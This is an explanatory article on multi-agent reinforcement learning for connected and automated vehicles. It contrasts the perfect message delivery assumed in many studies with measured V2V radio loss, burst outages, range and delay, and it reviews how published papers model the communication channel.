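# Perfect and realistic vehicle-to-vehicle communication in multi-agent reinforcement learning

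## How vehicles learn to coordinate by exchanging messages

Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication is the direct exchange of radio messages between vehicles. A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges these messages, so it can act on information that its own sensors do not supply. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is one way to train a group of such vehicles to cooperate. In MARL, several decision-makers act in a shared environment, usually a simulated one, and each gradually improves its policy through trial and error guided by a reward. A policy is the rule that turns what a vehicle observes and receives into an action. Many MARL studies of V2V communication assume that every message arrives instantly and intact. Real radio links have limited range and lose or delay messages, so it is uncertain how well the simulated results would hold on real roads.

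### Two cars at a crossing

Two CAVs approach a crossing without traffic lights, one from the south and one from the west, both at 50 km/h. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi et al., 2023), a review of the field, lists the usual equipment: satellite and inertial positioning, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. With these, the first car can measure its own position and speed and track the second car, unless a building or truck blocks the view. But no sensor measures what the second car is about to do. If both cars' policies choose to go, neither car can detect the conflict until the other is already moving into the junction.

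Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, simulated a crossing of this kind with four approaches. The front CAV in each lane chooses Stop or Go once it is within 55 m of the stop line, or about four seconds away at 50 km/h. It sends its choice to the other CAVs making the same decision, and each then runs a local check. A CAV that chose Go keeps that choice only if its path does not conflict with that of a higher-priority CAV that is also going. Otherwise it switches to Stop. Priority depends on factors such as waiting time and queue length.

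Half the vehicles in the main scenario have human drivers and transmit nothing. A roadside unit, a radio station beside the road, observes these vehicles and broadcasts their positions and movements. Each CAV estimates the drivers' intentions from how their vehicles have been moving.

### The formal model and the link variable

Researchers usually write such a task as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralized" means that each vehicle chooses its own action, and "partially observable" that none of them has the whole picture. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives the standard definition, which runs as follows for traffic. At each time step the road has a true state s: the position, speed and route of every vehicle. Vehicle i gets an observation o_i, which covers part of that state, and picks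 an action a_i. The state and the actions of all vehicles together fix the probabilities of the next state, and the whole group receives one shared reward r. The aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward

J = E[ r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nothing in this definition mentions messages, so studies of communication extend it. *IntNet* (2026), a framework for cooperative driving, adds a set of messages and a protocol that combines them into an input for the policy. Its model has no term for a message that goes missing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) supplies one. Let m_ij be the message that vehicle i sends to vehicle j, and let L_ij be a link variable that equals 1 if this message arrives and 0 if it does not. What vehicle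 i receives in one step is then

M_i = { L_ji · m_ji for every other vehicle j },

and its policy π_i(a_i | o_i, M_i) gives the probability of each action, given the observation and the messages that got through. A perfect channel sets every link variable to 1, at every step.

A group of N vehicles has N(N−1) links, because each direction counts separately. The two cars at the crossing therefore have two links. Suppose both cars want to go, their paths conflict, and both rank car 1 first. If L_12 is 1, car 2 receives car 1's Go and stops. L_21 then makes no difference, because car 1 goes either way. If L_12 is 0 and car 2 has no earlier message from car 1 to fall back on, the intention check leaves both cars on Go. The same number of lost packets can have quite different consequences, depending on which link fails.

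In the 2025 formulation, the link variable is a function of the part of the state that concerns the two vehicles, so it can represent both random loss and a receiver that is too far away. It represents delay less well, because a late message is absent at first and then arrives a few steps later, out of date. As written, the product L_ji · m_ji also turns a lost message into a zero, and a policy that receives only the product cannot distinguish this from a message whose content was zero. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the most recent valid message from each sender until a newer one replaces it.

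Perfect communication can also change the type of problem the vehicles face. Amato associates "fast, free and perfect communication" with centralized execution, in which every agent's action can depend on the information of all the others. If each car could send everything it observes, instantly and without loss, one controller could in effect drive them all. For tasks of limited length, finding the best plan for a single controller with incomplete information is a PSPACE problem, which Amato describes as essentially exponential, while finding the best set of separate policies is NEXP-complete, or essentially doubly exponential. These are worst-case results, so they are weak evidence about any particular junction. A one-bit Go message also shares far less than everything a car observes, but a perfect channel removes more of the original difficulty as the messages carry more information.

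### Information that only the training needs

Most MARL methods use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, which normally happens in a simulator, the learning program can use any information, including the true state and every vehicle's actions. After training, each vehicle acts only on the information available to it.

A well-known early example is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Each agent has two neural networks: an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The training procedure uses this estimate to improve the actor. The critic takes in the actions of all agents, together with information about the state, such as everyone's observations. From one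 car's viewpoint, the same action in the same situation leads to different results as training proceeds, because the other cars' policies are changing too. Giving the critic everyone's actions removes this source of drift. After training, only the actors run, and they use local observations.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that MADDPG has largely given way to newer methods such as MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization), although the centralized critic is still widely used. MAPPO keeps learning stable by limiting how far each update can move the policy. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested MAPPO with a value function, the counterpart of the critic, that had global information the agents lacked. This was possible because the value function is used only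 during training. A version whose value function had only local information did about as well on most of their StarCraft battle maps.

The critic needs no radio because it reads its inputs from the simulator's memory. It is not in the car, so packet loss on the road cannot affect it. Hua and colleagues therefore class MADDPG with the methods that operate without communication among agents. A message that the actor needs as input, however, has to travel by radio while the car is driving, so it can be lost.

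One system can use both sorts of information, and the label does not separate them. In Fan and colleagues' intersection system, the critic is dropped after training, but the vehicles continue to exchange their states and Stop/Go intentions on the road. "Centralized training" here means pooling the experience of all CAVs to update one shared pair of networks. The critic has no global view and works from what the individual car has received. One has to look at the actor's inputs to find out what information a policy needs to receive by radio.

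### State, intention and learned vectors

Messages differ in what they carry. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, distinguishes sharing state, such as a vehicle's position, from sharing intent, such as its planned trajectory. It also lists seeking agreement on a plan, such as a coordinated merge. MARL adds messages whose meaning is not fixed in advance.

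A state message reports where a vehicle is and how it is moving. The records at the simulated crossing contain position, speed, acceleration, distance to the stop line, waiting time, lane and turning direction. The receiver might have measured some of this itself if it had a clear view. An old record is still useful, because a receiver that has the car's speed and the record's age can correct most of the position error. At 50 km/h, that error is about 7 m for a record half a second old.

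At the crossing, an intention message contains the sender's identity, its choice of Stop or Go, and the time of the decision. Sensors can't detect such a choice directly, so Fan and colleagues estimate the intentions of human drivers with a separate network. The network takes in a short history of each vehicle's speed, acceleration and hesitations, and its outputs include the risk that the vehicle will enter the junction within the next second. Old intentions are more misleading than old positions. If a car switches from Stop to Go after sending a message, the message is wrong, and the receiver can't calculate the new choice from the old one.

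Learned vectors are lists of numbers that one neural network produces and another takes in. Training adjusts the sender and receiver together so that the exchange raises the reward, and no engineer decides what the numbers stand for. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, found that most systems send an encoding of local information, which may include the sender's observations or its intended actions. A learned vector can therefore mix state and intention in proportions that nobody specified. In a recent driving example, *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026), a central agent observes all the traffic and produces one short vector, a "proto-plan", which each vehicle combines with its own observations to choose an action. The vector stays the same length however many vehicles there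 are.

Emergent protocols of this kind are efficient, but *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes them as often brittle and hard to interpret. An engineer can write a rule for filling a gap in a series of positions, because a position has units and changes according to the laws of motion. It is much less clear what rule could fill in a missing vector whose meaning exists only between two trained networks.

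### The channel in the first learned protocols

In *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) reported that deep networks had learned their own messages through reinforcement learning, to their knowledge for the first time. Later that year, the same group introduced differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

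During training, DIAL's agents send real numbers as messages, and the receiver's error signal passes back through them to adjust the sender's network directly. During use, the system rounds each number to 0 or 1 because the task allows only discrete messages. Foerster and colleagues added random noise to the training channel and found it essential. The noise pushes the messages toward two well-separated values, which remain distinct after rounding. This makes DIAL an early case of training on a deliberately imperfect channel, although the noise only distorts messages and never drops them.

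*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) presents CommNet, in which each agent receives the average of the vectors that the others send. One of the test tasks is a traffic junction on a 14-by-14 grid with up to ten cars, each of which can advance or brake. A car can see only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it but "can communicate to all other cars". A run of 40 steps counts as a failure if any two cars collide.

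With the simplest type of network, 20.6 percent of runs failed when the cars exchanged no messages and 2.2 percent failed with CommNet. With a network that has memory, the figures were 9.4 and 1.6 percent. The policy trained and tested without messages is a no-communication baseline, used to measure how much communication helps. CommNet lowered the failure rate by about 18 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second, where the gain was smaller because cars with memory managed better on their own. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the cars' sight altogether, so that they had only messages to rely on, CommNet still succeeded 90 percent of the time.

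They also tried letting cars exchange messages only within a certain range. On a harder map with four connected junctions, this version failed in 21.1 percent of runs, against 22.5 percent when every car could reach every other and 26.9 percent without messages. The results varied by several points between repetitions, so they are only weak evidence for this ranking, but limiting the range did no visible harm. In the formal model, this version sets the link variable to 0 for cars out of range of each other and to 1 for all other pairs. Zhu and colleagues note that basic CommNet requires instantaneous communication with all agents, and they group it with DIAL among the early methods that connect every agent to every other.

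With ten cars there are 90 links per step, so a full 40-step run at the basic junction has up to 3,600 link variables. The 1.6 percent failure rate applies when all of them are 1, and it may be different when some are 0.

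## What a real vehicle-to-vehicle radio link delivers

On a real road, a link variable equals 1 only if the shared channel has room for the message, obstacles don't block it, and the signal arrives strong enough to decode. Following one status message from the sending car to a nearby car shows what can go wrong.

### The message and the radio

US cars share their position, speed and direction through the Basic Safety Message (BSM), and European cars through the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). A US car sends a BSM ten times a second. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 39 bytes of vehicle data in each BSM. A header and a digital signature, which lets receivers check who sent the message, bring the message to 139 bytes. Every fifth message also includes the sender's full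 security certificate and is 301 bytes long.

The European interval varies with how the vehicle moves. In the simulations of *Prediction of inter packet arrival times for enhanced NR-V2X sidelink scheduling* (2023), cars on a curved highway sent a CAM every 266 to 350 milliseconds on average, depending on the scheduling method. The drive tests for *Berlin V2X* (2022), a set of radio measurements from up to four cars, used 69-byte CAMs and 1,000-byte collective perception messages, which describe the objects that a car's sensors have detected. A learned vector of 64 four-byte numbers would take 256 bytes before the header and signature, so it would use more of the channel than an ordinary status message.

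Two competing technologies carry these messages in the 5.9 GHz band. IEEE 802.11p, which US engineers usually call DSRC (dedicated short-range communications), is a form of Wi-Fi. Cellular V2X (C-V2X) comes from 3GPP, the standards body for mobile phones. *Performance Analysis of C-V2X Mode 4 Communication* (Eckermann, Kahlert and Wietfeld, 2019) dates 802.11p to 2010 and C-V2X to 2017. The C-V2X sidelink connects vehicles directly and works without phone coverage. Its original version uses LTE, the 4G phone standard, and a newer one uses 5G.

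Large-scale deployment is still limited, according to *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026). In the United States, policy has moved toward C-V2X. Utah's transport department (UDOT), which has installed both technologies, reported that the federal radio regulator was cutting the spectrum for vehicle communication and had signalled a preference for C-V2X. Most V2X infrastructure uses the LTE version of C-V2X, according to Abrar and colleagues. Because rollout has been slow, road measurements come mostly from small test fleets, and evidence on dense traffic comes mostly from simulation.

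### Finding room on a shared channel

The sender broadcasts its message and gets no acknowledgement, so it usually can't tell which cars missed it. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (Bazzi, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) describes the 5G sidelink's remedy, blind retransmission, in which a car can repeat each packet up to 32 times whether or not anyone needs the repeat. The repeats improve the chance of reception but also fill the channel.

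All the cars in an area share that channel. An 802.11p radio listens first and waits if someone else is transmitting. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) simulates both technologies and models this as CSMA/CA (carrier-sense multiple access with collision avoidance). For C-V2X it uses semi-persistent scheduling, in which each car reserves a repeating place in a grid of time slots and frequencies. The car's radio monitors the channel for a second and rules out places reserved by cars with strong signals. If too few places remain, it also allows places reserved by cars with weaker signals, which are usually farther away. It then picks an available place at random and keeps it for 5 to 15 messages before considering a change.

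Two cars can still pick the same time slot and frequency. They may choose at the same moment, before either has announced its reservation. They may also be hidden terminals, cars that are too far apart to receive each other's signals but are both in range of a third car between them. Two cars that transmit in the same time slot also miss each other's messages, even on different frequencies, because these radios can't receive while they transmit.

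Channel capacity is also limited. The US profile for C-V2X divides a 20 MHz channel into ten subchannels and time into one-millisecond slots, which gives 1,000 units every 100 milliseconds. In the simulations by Abrar and colleagues, a car with today's signatures reserves two units per BSM. About 500 messages would fit into every 100 milliseconds if all cars within range coordinated perfectly, and fewer would fit if they chose units at random.

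It is less certain how much traffic it takes to degrade reception. The usual measure is the packet reception ratio (PRR), the share of messages that receivers at a given distance get. Some papers call it the packet delivery ratio. The packet loss rate is one minus the PRR. Abrar and colleagues simulated an intersection with traffic lights and measured reception at a roadside unit with a clear view. At 10 to 30 vehicles per kilometer, about 95 percent of messages arrived. At 40 vehicles per kilometer, reception started at about 85 percent even close to the receiver. The signal is strong there, so competing transmissions probably caused the losses.

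Eckermann and colleagues got better results in what they considered a worst case, with 250 cars in a 100 by 100 meter square. PRR was about 98 percent with a 20 MHz channel and below 95 percent with a 10 MHz channel. But every car could receive signals from every other car, so there were no hidden terminals, and the cars used a faster transmission setting, which takes up less of the channel per message. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*, which uses recorded vehicle movements, adds that synthetic traffic may overstate congestion.

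### Path loss, obstacles and fading

Even with the channel to itself, a signal weakens on the way. Engineers measure this path loss in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB means a tenfold drop in power. Abrar and colleagues take their formulas from guidelines of the International Telecommunication Union. With the distance d in meters, the frequency f in gigahertz and the effective antenna heights h₁ and h₂ in meters, the loss in dB is

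clear path, up to the breakpoint: 22·log₁₀(d) + 28 + 20·log₁₀(f)

clear path, beyond the breakpoint: 40·log₁₀(d) + 7.8 − 18·log₁₀(h₁) − 18·log₁₀(h₂) + 2·log₁₀(f)

path blocked by buildings: 36.7·log₁₀(d) + 22.7 + 26·log₁₀(f).

The breakpoint distance is 4·h₁·h₂·f/c, where h₁ and h₂ are the effective antenna heights, f is the frequency in hertz and c is the speed of light. Beyond it, the reflection from the road increasingly cancels the direct signal, and received power falls with the fourth power of distance. For two antennas with an effective height of 1.5 m, the breakpoint is at about 177 m.

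At 100 m, the formulas give a loss of about 87 dB on a clear path and 116 dB on a blocked one. The buildings add 29 dB of loss, which makes the blocked signal about 750 times weaker. A typical transmitter sends at 23 dBm, or 0.2 watts (dBm is power in decibels relative to one milliwatt), so the received signal is −64 dBm on the clear path and −93 dBm on the blocked one. The radios in a large European field trial needed about −95 dBm to decode a message, so the blocked signal would be barely strong enough.

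Fading can easily use up such a small margin. Copies of the signal reflect off walls, vehicles and the ground, and they reinforce or cancel one another depending on the exact positions of the cars. In the common Rayleigh model, which suits places with many reflections, the share of messages that fading makes too weak to decode is

1 − exp(−P_min / P_mean),

where P_min is the power that the receiver needs and P_mean is the average power that arrives. In the example, this comes to less than 0.1 percent on the clear path and about 48 percent on the blocked path. The calculation is rough and leaves out antenna gain and interference, but it helps explain a striking result in the simulations by Abrar and colleagues. With buildings in the way, reception did not reach 90 percent at any distance, even in light traffic.

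*Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications with Urban Intersection Path Loss Models* (Abdulla, Steinmetz and Wymeersch, 2016) gives separate formulas for cars on the same road and cars on crossing roads. On the same road, received power falls as d^−1.68, where d is the distance between the cars. On crossing roads, it falls as (d₁·d₂)^−1.68, where d₁ and d₂ are the cars' distances from the center of the junction and both are more than about 15 m. Doubling the distances lowers received power by 5 dB on the same road and by 10 dB around the corner. Once either car is within about 15 m of the center, the model replaces the product with the sum d₁ + d₂ because the signal can get around the corner more easily. In the four-way crossing of the previous section, cars begin choosing between Stop and Go 55 m before the stop line. If buildings stood at its corners, this model would treat cars on crossing roads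 as blocked from each other at that point.

Other vehicles also obstruct the signal, because car antennas are only about 1.5 m above the road. Boban (2012), in *Realistic and Efficient Channel Modeling for Vehicular Networks*, parked a van between two cars with 802.11p radios. The van weakened the signal by about 20 dB when the cars were 10 m apart and by 7 dB when they were 100 m apart. A truck 4 m tall weakened it by 27 dB at 26 m. Obstacles weaken the signal most when they are tall and close to the antennas. Nearly every message in these parking-lot tests still arrived, because at such short distances the signal was much stronger than the receiver needed.

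Li and Sun (2023), in *NLOS Dies Twice*, calculate a similar loss of 15 to 25 dB for each large vehicle. They add that one such vehicle can cut the effective range from 100 m to 50 m, and that a line of trucks may block the signal completely.

### What road tests measured

Boban then drove the two cars on three kinds of road around Pittsburgh: an interstate highway, a wide suburban avenue and downtown streets between tall buildings. The radios sent short messages ten times a second at a measured power of 10 dBm. In each setting, the cars drove for an hour during rush hour and an hour late at night, while a camera in the rear car recorded what was between them. The table shows how much the obstacles affected the radio link.

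| Between the two cars | Packet reception ratio | Loss of range at 90 percent reception |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Above 80 percent even at long distances, except beyond 400 m in the suburb | – |
| Other vehicles | At about 500 m: zero in the suburb, 30 percent downtown, still high on the highway | 40 percent downtown, 60 percent in the suburb |
| Buildings or hills | 20 percent or less at about 300 m | 85 percent on average |

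Below 100 m, vehicles between the two antennas had almost no effect on reception. The good highway result may be partly due to long curves, where a vehicle blocks less of the view between the antennas.

*Exploring the Practical Limits of Cooperative Awareness in Vehicular Communications* (Boban and d'Orey, 2016) analyzed logs from DRIVE-C2X, the European field trial, which used a few more cars at four sites in 2012 and 2013. The cars drove in normal traffic and sent 100-byte CAMs ten times a second over the European version of 802.11p. Reception fell with distance, but unevenly, because road reflections and obstacles kept changing.

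Boban and d'Orey also calculated awareness, the share of surrounding cars from which a vehicle receives at least one message per second. This is an easier target than the PRR, since nine of the ten messages a car sends each second can fail. The next table gives the distance beyond which awareness between cars fell below 90 percent.

| Site | Cars | Transmit power | Highway | Suburb | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
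| Gothenburg, Sweden | 6 | 10–20 dBm | 100 m | 100 m | – |
| Helmond, Netherlands | 9 | 10–20 dBm | 250 m | 150 m | – |
| Tampere, Finland | 3 | 10–20 dBm | 400 m | 350 m | 200 m |
| Trento, Italy | 3 or 4 | 27 dBm | 200 m | – | – |

Reception distances on highways alone range from 100 to 400 m, so labels such as "highway" or "suburb" do not predict reception well. Antenna position, cable losses and local surroundings differed between the sites, and individual cars at the same site also differed noticeably.

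Field results for C-V2X look better at first. *A survey on road safety and traffic efficiency vehicular applications* (2024) reports tests in which one LTE roadside unit had an effective range of 1,400 m with a clear line of sight and at least 400 m without it. A unit on a bridge had a PRR above 90 percent out to at least 550 m. In Chattanooga, a team tested C-V2X and DSRC side by side with messages from traffic lights. *Connected and Automated Vehicles Investment and Smart Infrastructure in Tennessee Part 3* (2023) reports maximum ranges of 514 m for C-V2X and 427 m for DSRC. DSRC also lost more packets, and obstacles affected it more.

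These are all links between a car and a roadside unit, which often has a high antenna, so the results are a poor guide to links between two cars. On the Trento highway, where roadside antennas were 9 to 11 m up and used more power, 90 percent awareness reached 650 m, compared with 200 m between cars.

*CooperScene* (2026), a benchmark for vehicles that share sensor data, reports 38 percent packet loss and 31 milliseconds of latency for C-V2X, both of which varied over time. Sensor data takes up far more of the channel than a status message, so this loss rate does not apply to BSMs.

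### Range depends on the threshold

Whether Trento or Tampere had the better radio link depends on the measure. The cars in Trento sometimes received each other's messages from more than 1,000 m away, while those in Tampere reached about 600 m on the highway. But the distance for 90 percent awareness was 400 m in Tampere and only 200 m in Trento.

Boban and d'Orey avoid this confusion by defining two ranges. The maximum range is the distance beyond which no packets arrive. The effective range is the distance within which the PRR stays above a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. Bazzi and colleagues follow 3GPP in using a stricter threshold of 0.95. *VALISENS* (2025) reports a range of at least 1 km for a test bed in Dresden, but this is a maximum range with a clear view, which the paper describes as a best case.

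The threshold also affects how much obstacles appear to reduce range. In the Pittsburgh tests, vehicles between the sender and receiver shortened the range by about 25 percent at a threshold of 0.95, but the reduction settled at around 50 percent as the threshold dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. Setting a simulation's "communication range" to 300 m therefore specifies little about the radio without also giving the share of messages that arrive at that distance and the obstacles along the way.

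### Single losses and bursts

Two links with the same PRR can affect driving very differently, because PRR does not show how losses are spread over time. The simplest model, independent loss, assumes that each message is lost with the same probability p, regardless of what happens to the others. The probability of losing k particular messages in a row is then p^k.

*Toward Safe and Energy-Efficient 5G NR V2X Communications in Rural Environments* (2025) makes this assumption to keep its analysis simple. It derives the distance that a car drives before a correct packet arrives as

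v/f + (N − 1)·(1 − PRR)·v/f,

with speed v, f messages a second and N packets. The formula overestimates this distance, because it also counts losses that occur after the first success. For 20 m/s, 10 messages a second, a PRR of 0.7 and N = 10, it gives 7.4 m, whereas the average under independent loss is v/(f·PRR), or 2.9 m.

The independence assumption errs in the other direction, because a truck that blocks one message will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Slot reservations have a similar effect, since if two cars reserve the same slot, their messages will clash again in the next cycle. Eckermann and colleagues warn that cars which rarely change their slots have more bursts of lost messages, and that two such cars might never receive each other's messages. In their crowded square, at least 99 percent of the gaps between received messages were no longer than 100 milliseconds,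 but with more than 200 cars on a 10 MHz channel, the longest 0.1 percent exceeded a second.

The DRIVE-C2X logs give a rough estimate of this effect's strength. Each car sends ten messages per second, so if losses were independent, awareness over one second would be 1 − (1 − PRR)^10. Boban and d'Orey had to replace the 10 with a fitted exponent between about 2 and 8, depending on the data set, which means that ten real messages gave only as much awareness as two to eight independent ones. At a PRR of 0.5, independent loss predicts 99.9 percent awareness, but an exponent of 2 gives only 75 percent. They also found that, for the same reason, sending more than two or three messages per second helped little, while increasing transmit power helped a lot.

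The usual model of bursts is the Gilbert-Elliott model, a two-state Markov chain. At each message the link is in either a good or a bad state, and the next state depends only on the current one. The model has four parameters, which are the loss probability in each state, the probability g of moving from good to bad, and the probability b of moving from bad to good. In the long run, the link is in the bad state for a fraction g/(g + b) of the time, and a bad spell lasts 1/b messages on average.

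If a link loses 30 percent of its messages independently, the probability that five given consecutive messages all fail is 0.3^5 = 0.00243. Now suppose the link has a bad state, in which every message fails, and a good state, in which none do. If the bad state persists with probability 0.9 from one message to the next, and the good state turns bad with probability g ≈ 0.043, the average loss is still 30 percent. But the probability of losing all five messages is now 0.3 × 0.9^4 = 0.197, which is 81 times higher. At 10 messages a second, five losses last half a second, during which a car traveling at 20 m/s covers 10 m.

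Such an outage, a run of at least five losses, begins about once a minute with independent loss and about every five seconds in the burst model. The ratio is about 12 rather than 81 because the bursts also last longer, and one long burst contains many sets of five consecutive losses.

The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, and real persistence depends on speed, traffic and surroundings. Even a well-fitted two-state model may miss the longest outages. In such a model, the probability of an outage shrinks by a constant factor with each additional message it lasts. Boban and d'Orey cite earlier measurements in which the times between received messages follow a power law, so very long gaps are more common than in the model.

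Engineers sometimes accept slightly higher average packet loss to avoid long gaps between received messages. The US profile for C-V2X requires cars to send an occasional message outside their reserved slot, which breaks up repeated collisions. *Study of BSM Inter-Packet Gap Tails in C-V2X Networks* (2023) found that this shortened the longest gaps but reduced the PRR at 200 m by about 2 or 5 percent on a 20 MHz channel, depending on how often cars did it. The simulator Abrar and colleagues used lacks this feature, so their results may exaggerate repeated collisions.

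### Delay and the age of the latest message

Messages that arrive usually arrive quickly. *VALISENS* reports an average one-way delay of 3 milliseconds in Dresden, with a maximum of 5. Abrar and colleagues report a mean of about 52 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of around 97. Most of this longer delay is waiting time, because a car that has reserved one slot in every 100-millisecond cycle waits about half a cycle on average. The radio wave takes only about a microsecond to travel 320 m.

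These figures count only messages that arrived. In the simulations, mean delay was about the same on clear and blocked paths, although far fewer messages got through on the blocked ones. A receiver that misses a message has only the previous one until another arrives, so lost messages leave it with old information even when the measured delay is short.

The age of information captures both effects. It is the time since the sender generated the newest message that the receiver has. It rises steadily and drops each time a newer message arrives. With an interval T between messages, a constant delay D and k losses in a row, the age reaches (k + 1)·T + D just before the next reception. For T = 100 milliseconds, D = 50 milliseconds and five losses, the age reaches 650 milliseconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 13 m.

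Bazzi and colleagues measure the extreme case, a period in which two vehicles receive no updates from each other, which they call a wireless blind spot. They count only pairs within 100 m, where fresh information matters most for safety.

Averages show the cost of bursts as well. If X is the number of message intervals between one reception and the next, and E denotes an average, the mean age is

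D + T·E[X²] / (2·E[X]).

Because X is squared, a few long gaps raise the mean age more than many short ones. With T and D as above, the mean age is 100 milliseconds on a link with no losses. At 30 percent loss, the mean age is 143 milliseconds if the losses are independent and 400 milliseconds in the burst model. At 20 m/s, a car travels 2 m, 2.9 m and 8 m in those times.

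## What published studies assume about the channel

A simulator delivers every message unless someone programs it to lose some. It stores each vehicle's position and speed. At each time step, often a tenth of a second, the training program reads these values, assembles an input for every policy and sends the chosen actions back. The easiest way to give a policy another car's speed is to copy the number from the simulator's memory into the policy's input. Researchers may then describe the number as received over V2V, although the program does not model a radio link that could fail.

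### Four copied numbers

A merging study shows how little the assumption takes. Nakka, Chalaki and Malikopoulos (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Coordination Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained cars to merge from a ramp onto a single-lane highway, in a simulator that they wrote themselves. The input to car i's policy is

s_i = (p_i, v_i, p_k, v_k, p_j, v_j),

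where p is position, v is speed, k is the car directly ahead on the same road and j is the car ahead on the other road. Four of the six numbers describe other cars. Cars can share them anywhere inside a control zone 90 m long, where a coordinator passes information around without making decisions. In the formal model, every link variable inside the zone equals 1.

If every message went through the coordinator, each would need two successful transmissions in a real system. With 95 percent reception on both links and independent losses, about 90 percent of messages would get through.

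The merging task tolerates little error from old data. Training penalizes a car when the gap to the car ahead falls below 0.5 m. At the top speed of 15 m/s, a car covers 1.5 m in one time step, so a single missed update leaves its stored position off by three times that gap. If the receiver extrapolated from the last known speed, the error would be at most 1.5 cm after one step and would take almost 0.6 seconds to reach 0.5 m, because the cars accelerate or brake by at most 3 m/s². But the policy has no extrapolation step and doesn't receive the age of each message, so it has to treat every value as current.

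Nakka and colleagues demonstrated the policy in a few individual runs, one with eight cars, and reported smooth merging without collisions. They acknowledged that their cars "rely on accurate information from other CAVs" and are therefore not robust to uncertainties. They were already investigating errors and delays in communication.

### From perfect delivery to a simulated network

Some studies assume that every message arrives but make the contents less accurate. In *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control*, Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (2023) trained cars for intersections and highways on accurate shared states, then tested them with bounded errors added to the positions and speeds of other vehicles. Bounded errors are a reasonable model of sensor noise and of short gaps between messages, when the last reported position is only slightly wrong.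 They are a poor model of long outages, because the error in an old position keeps growing and no fixed bound covers an outage of unknown length. The policy also never has to act on a missing message, because it always receives a value, even if that value is wrong.

A roadside unit can take over the decisions as well as the sensing. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that a unit with lidar has a bird's-eye view of a crossing without traffic lights. The unit computes throttle, braking and steering for up to three cars and sends the commands through "simulated V2I communication" (vehicle-to-infrastructure). Its observations can be noisy and incomplete, but the paper gives no range, loss rate or delay for the commands, and no rule for what a car does when a command does not arrive.

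That omission matters because the cars depend on a steady stream of commands. A crossing took about 5.5 seconds, so at an assumed rate of ten commands a second, one car would need about 55. If each command independently had a 5 percent chance of being lost, all 55 would arrive in about 6 percent of crossings.

In 10,000 test runs for each setting, the system failed one to three times (0.01 to 0.03 percent). Autoware, an open-source driving system that controlled a single car, failed in 5.31 percent. The system had a learned policy, an overhead view and a flawless command link, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

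The simplest way to add loss is to drop each message with a fixed probability. Taghavi and Vahidi (2025), in *MARL-CC*, simulated 20 cars on an urban network with four intersections. Cars within 100 m of each other exchanged observations and intentions, 5 percent of packets were lost, and the delay varied around a mean of 50 milliseconds, or half a simulation step. A loss of 5 percent is optimistic for an urban crossing, where buildings kept reception below 90 percent in simulations by Abrar and colleagues.

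A single loss probability also fails to capture bursts of losses. If each car sends one message per 0.1-second step and 5 percent of messages are lost independently, a given link would lose five or more in a row about once in four days of driving. In the burst model from the previous section, where a bad state persists with probability 0.9, the same average loss produces such a run about every 30 seconds. A training run in *MARL-CC* lasts 50 seconds, so with independent losses the policy would rarely encounter a half-second outage on any particular link.

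Taghavi and Vahidi varied these settings and reported stable learning up to 20 percent loss or 80 milliseconds of delay. The average reward fell by 4 percent at that loss rate and by 3 percent at that delay, but it fell by 15 percent when the loss rose to 30 percent. These results deserve caution because the paper contains placeholder citations to "Author and Author" and its settings change between experiments, with a range of 80 m in one of them. The paper is more useful as an example of a constant-loss channel than as evidence that a policy can tolerate one.

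A physical model calculates reception from signal strength. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-MARL*, did this for a platoon of six vehicles on a 1 km stretch of highway. Each vehicle sends 190 bytes every 100 milliseconds at 23 dBm over a 10 MHz channel. The path loss in decibels is

PL(d) = A₀ + 21.5·log₁₀(d/d₀) + X,

where d is the distance, A₀ is the loss at a reference distance d₀, and X is a random term for obstacles, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 dB. Rayleigh fading adds rapid changes in signal strength.

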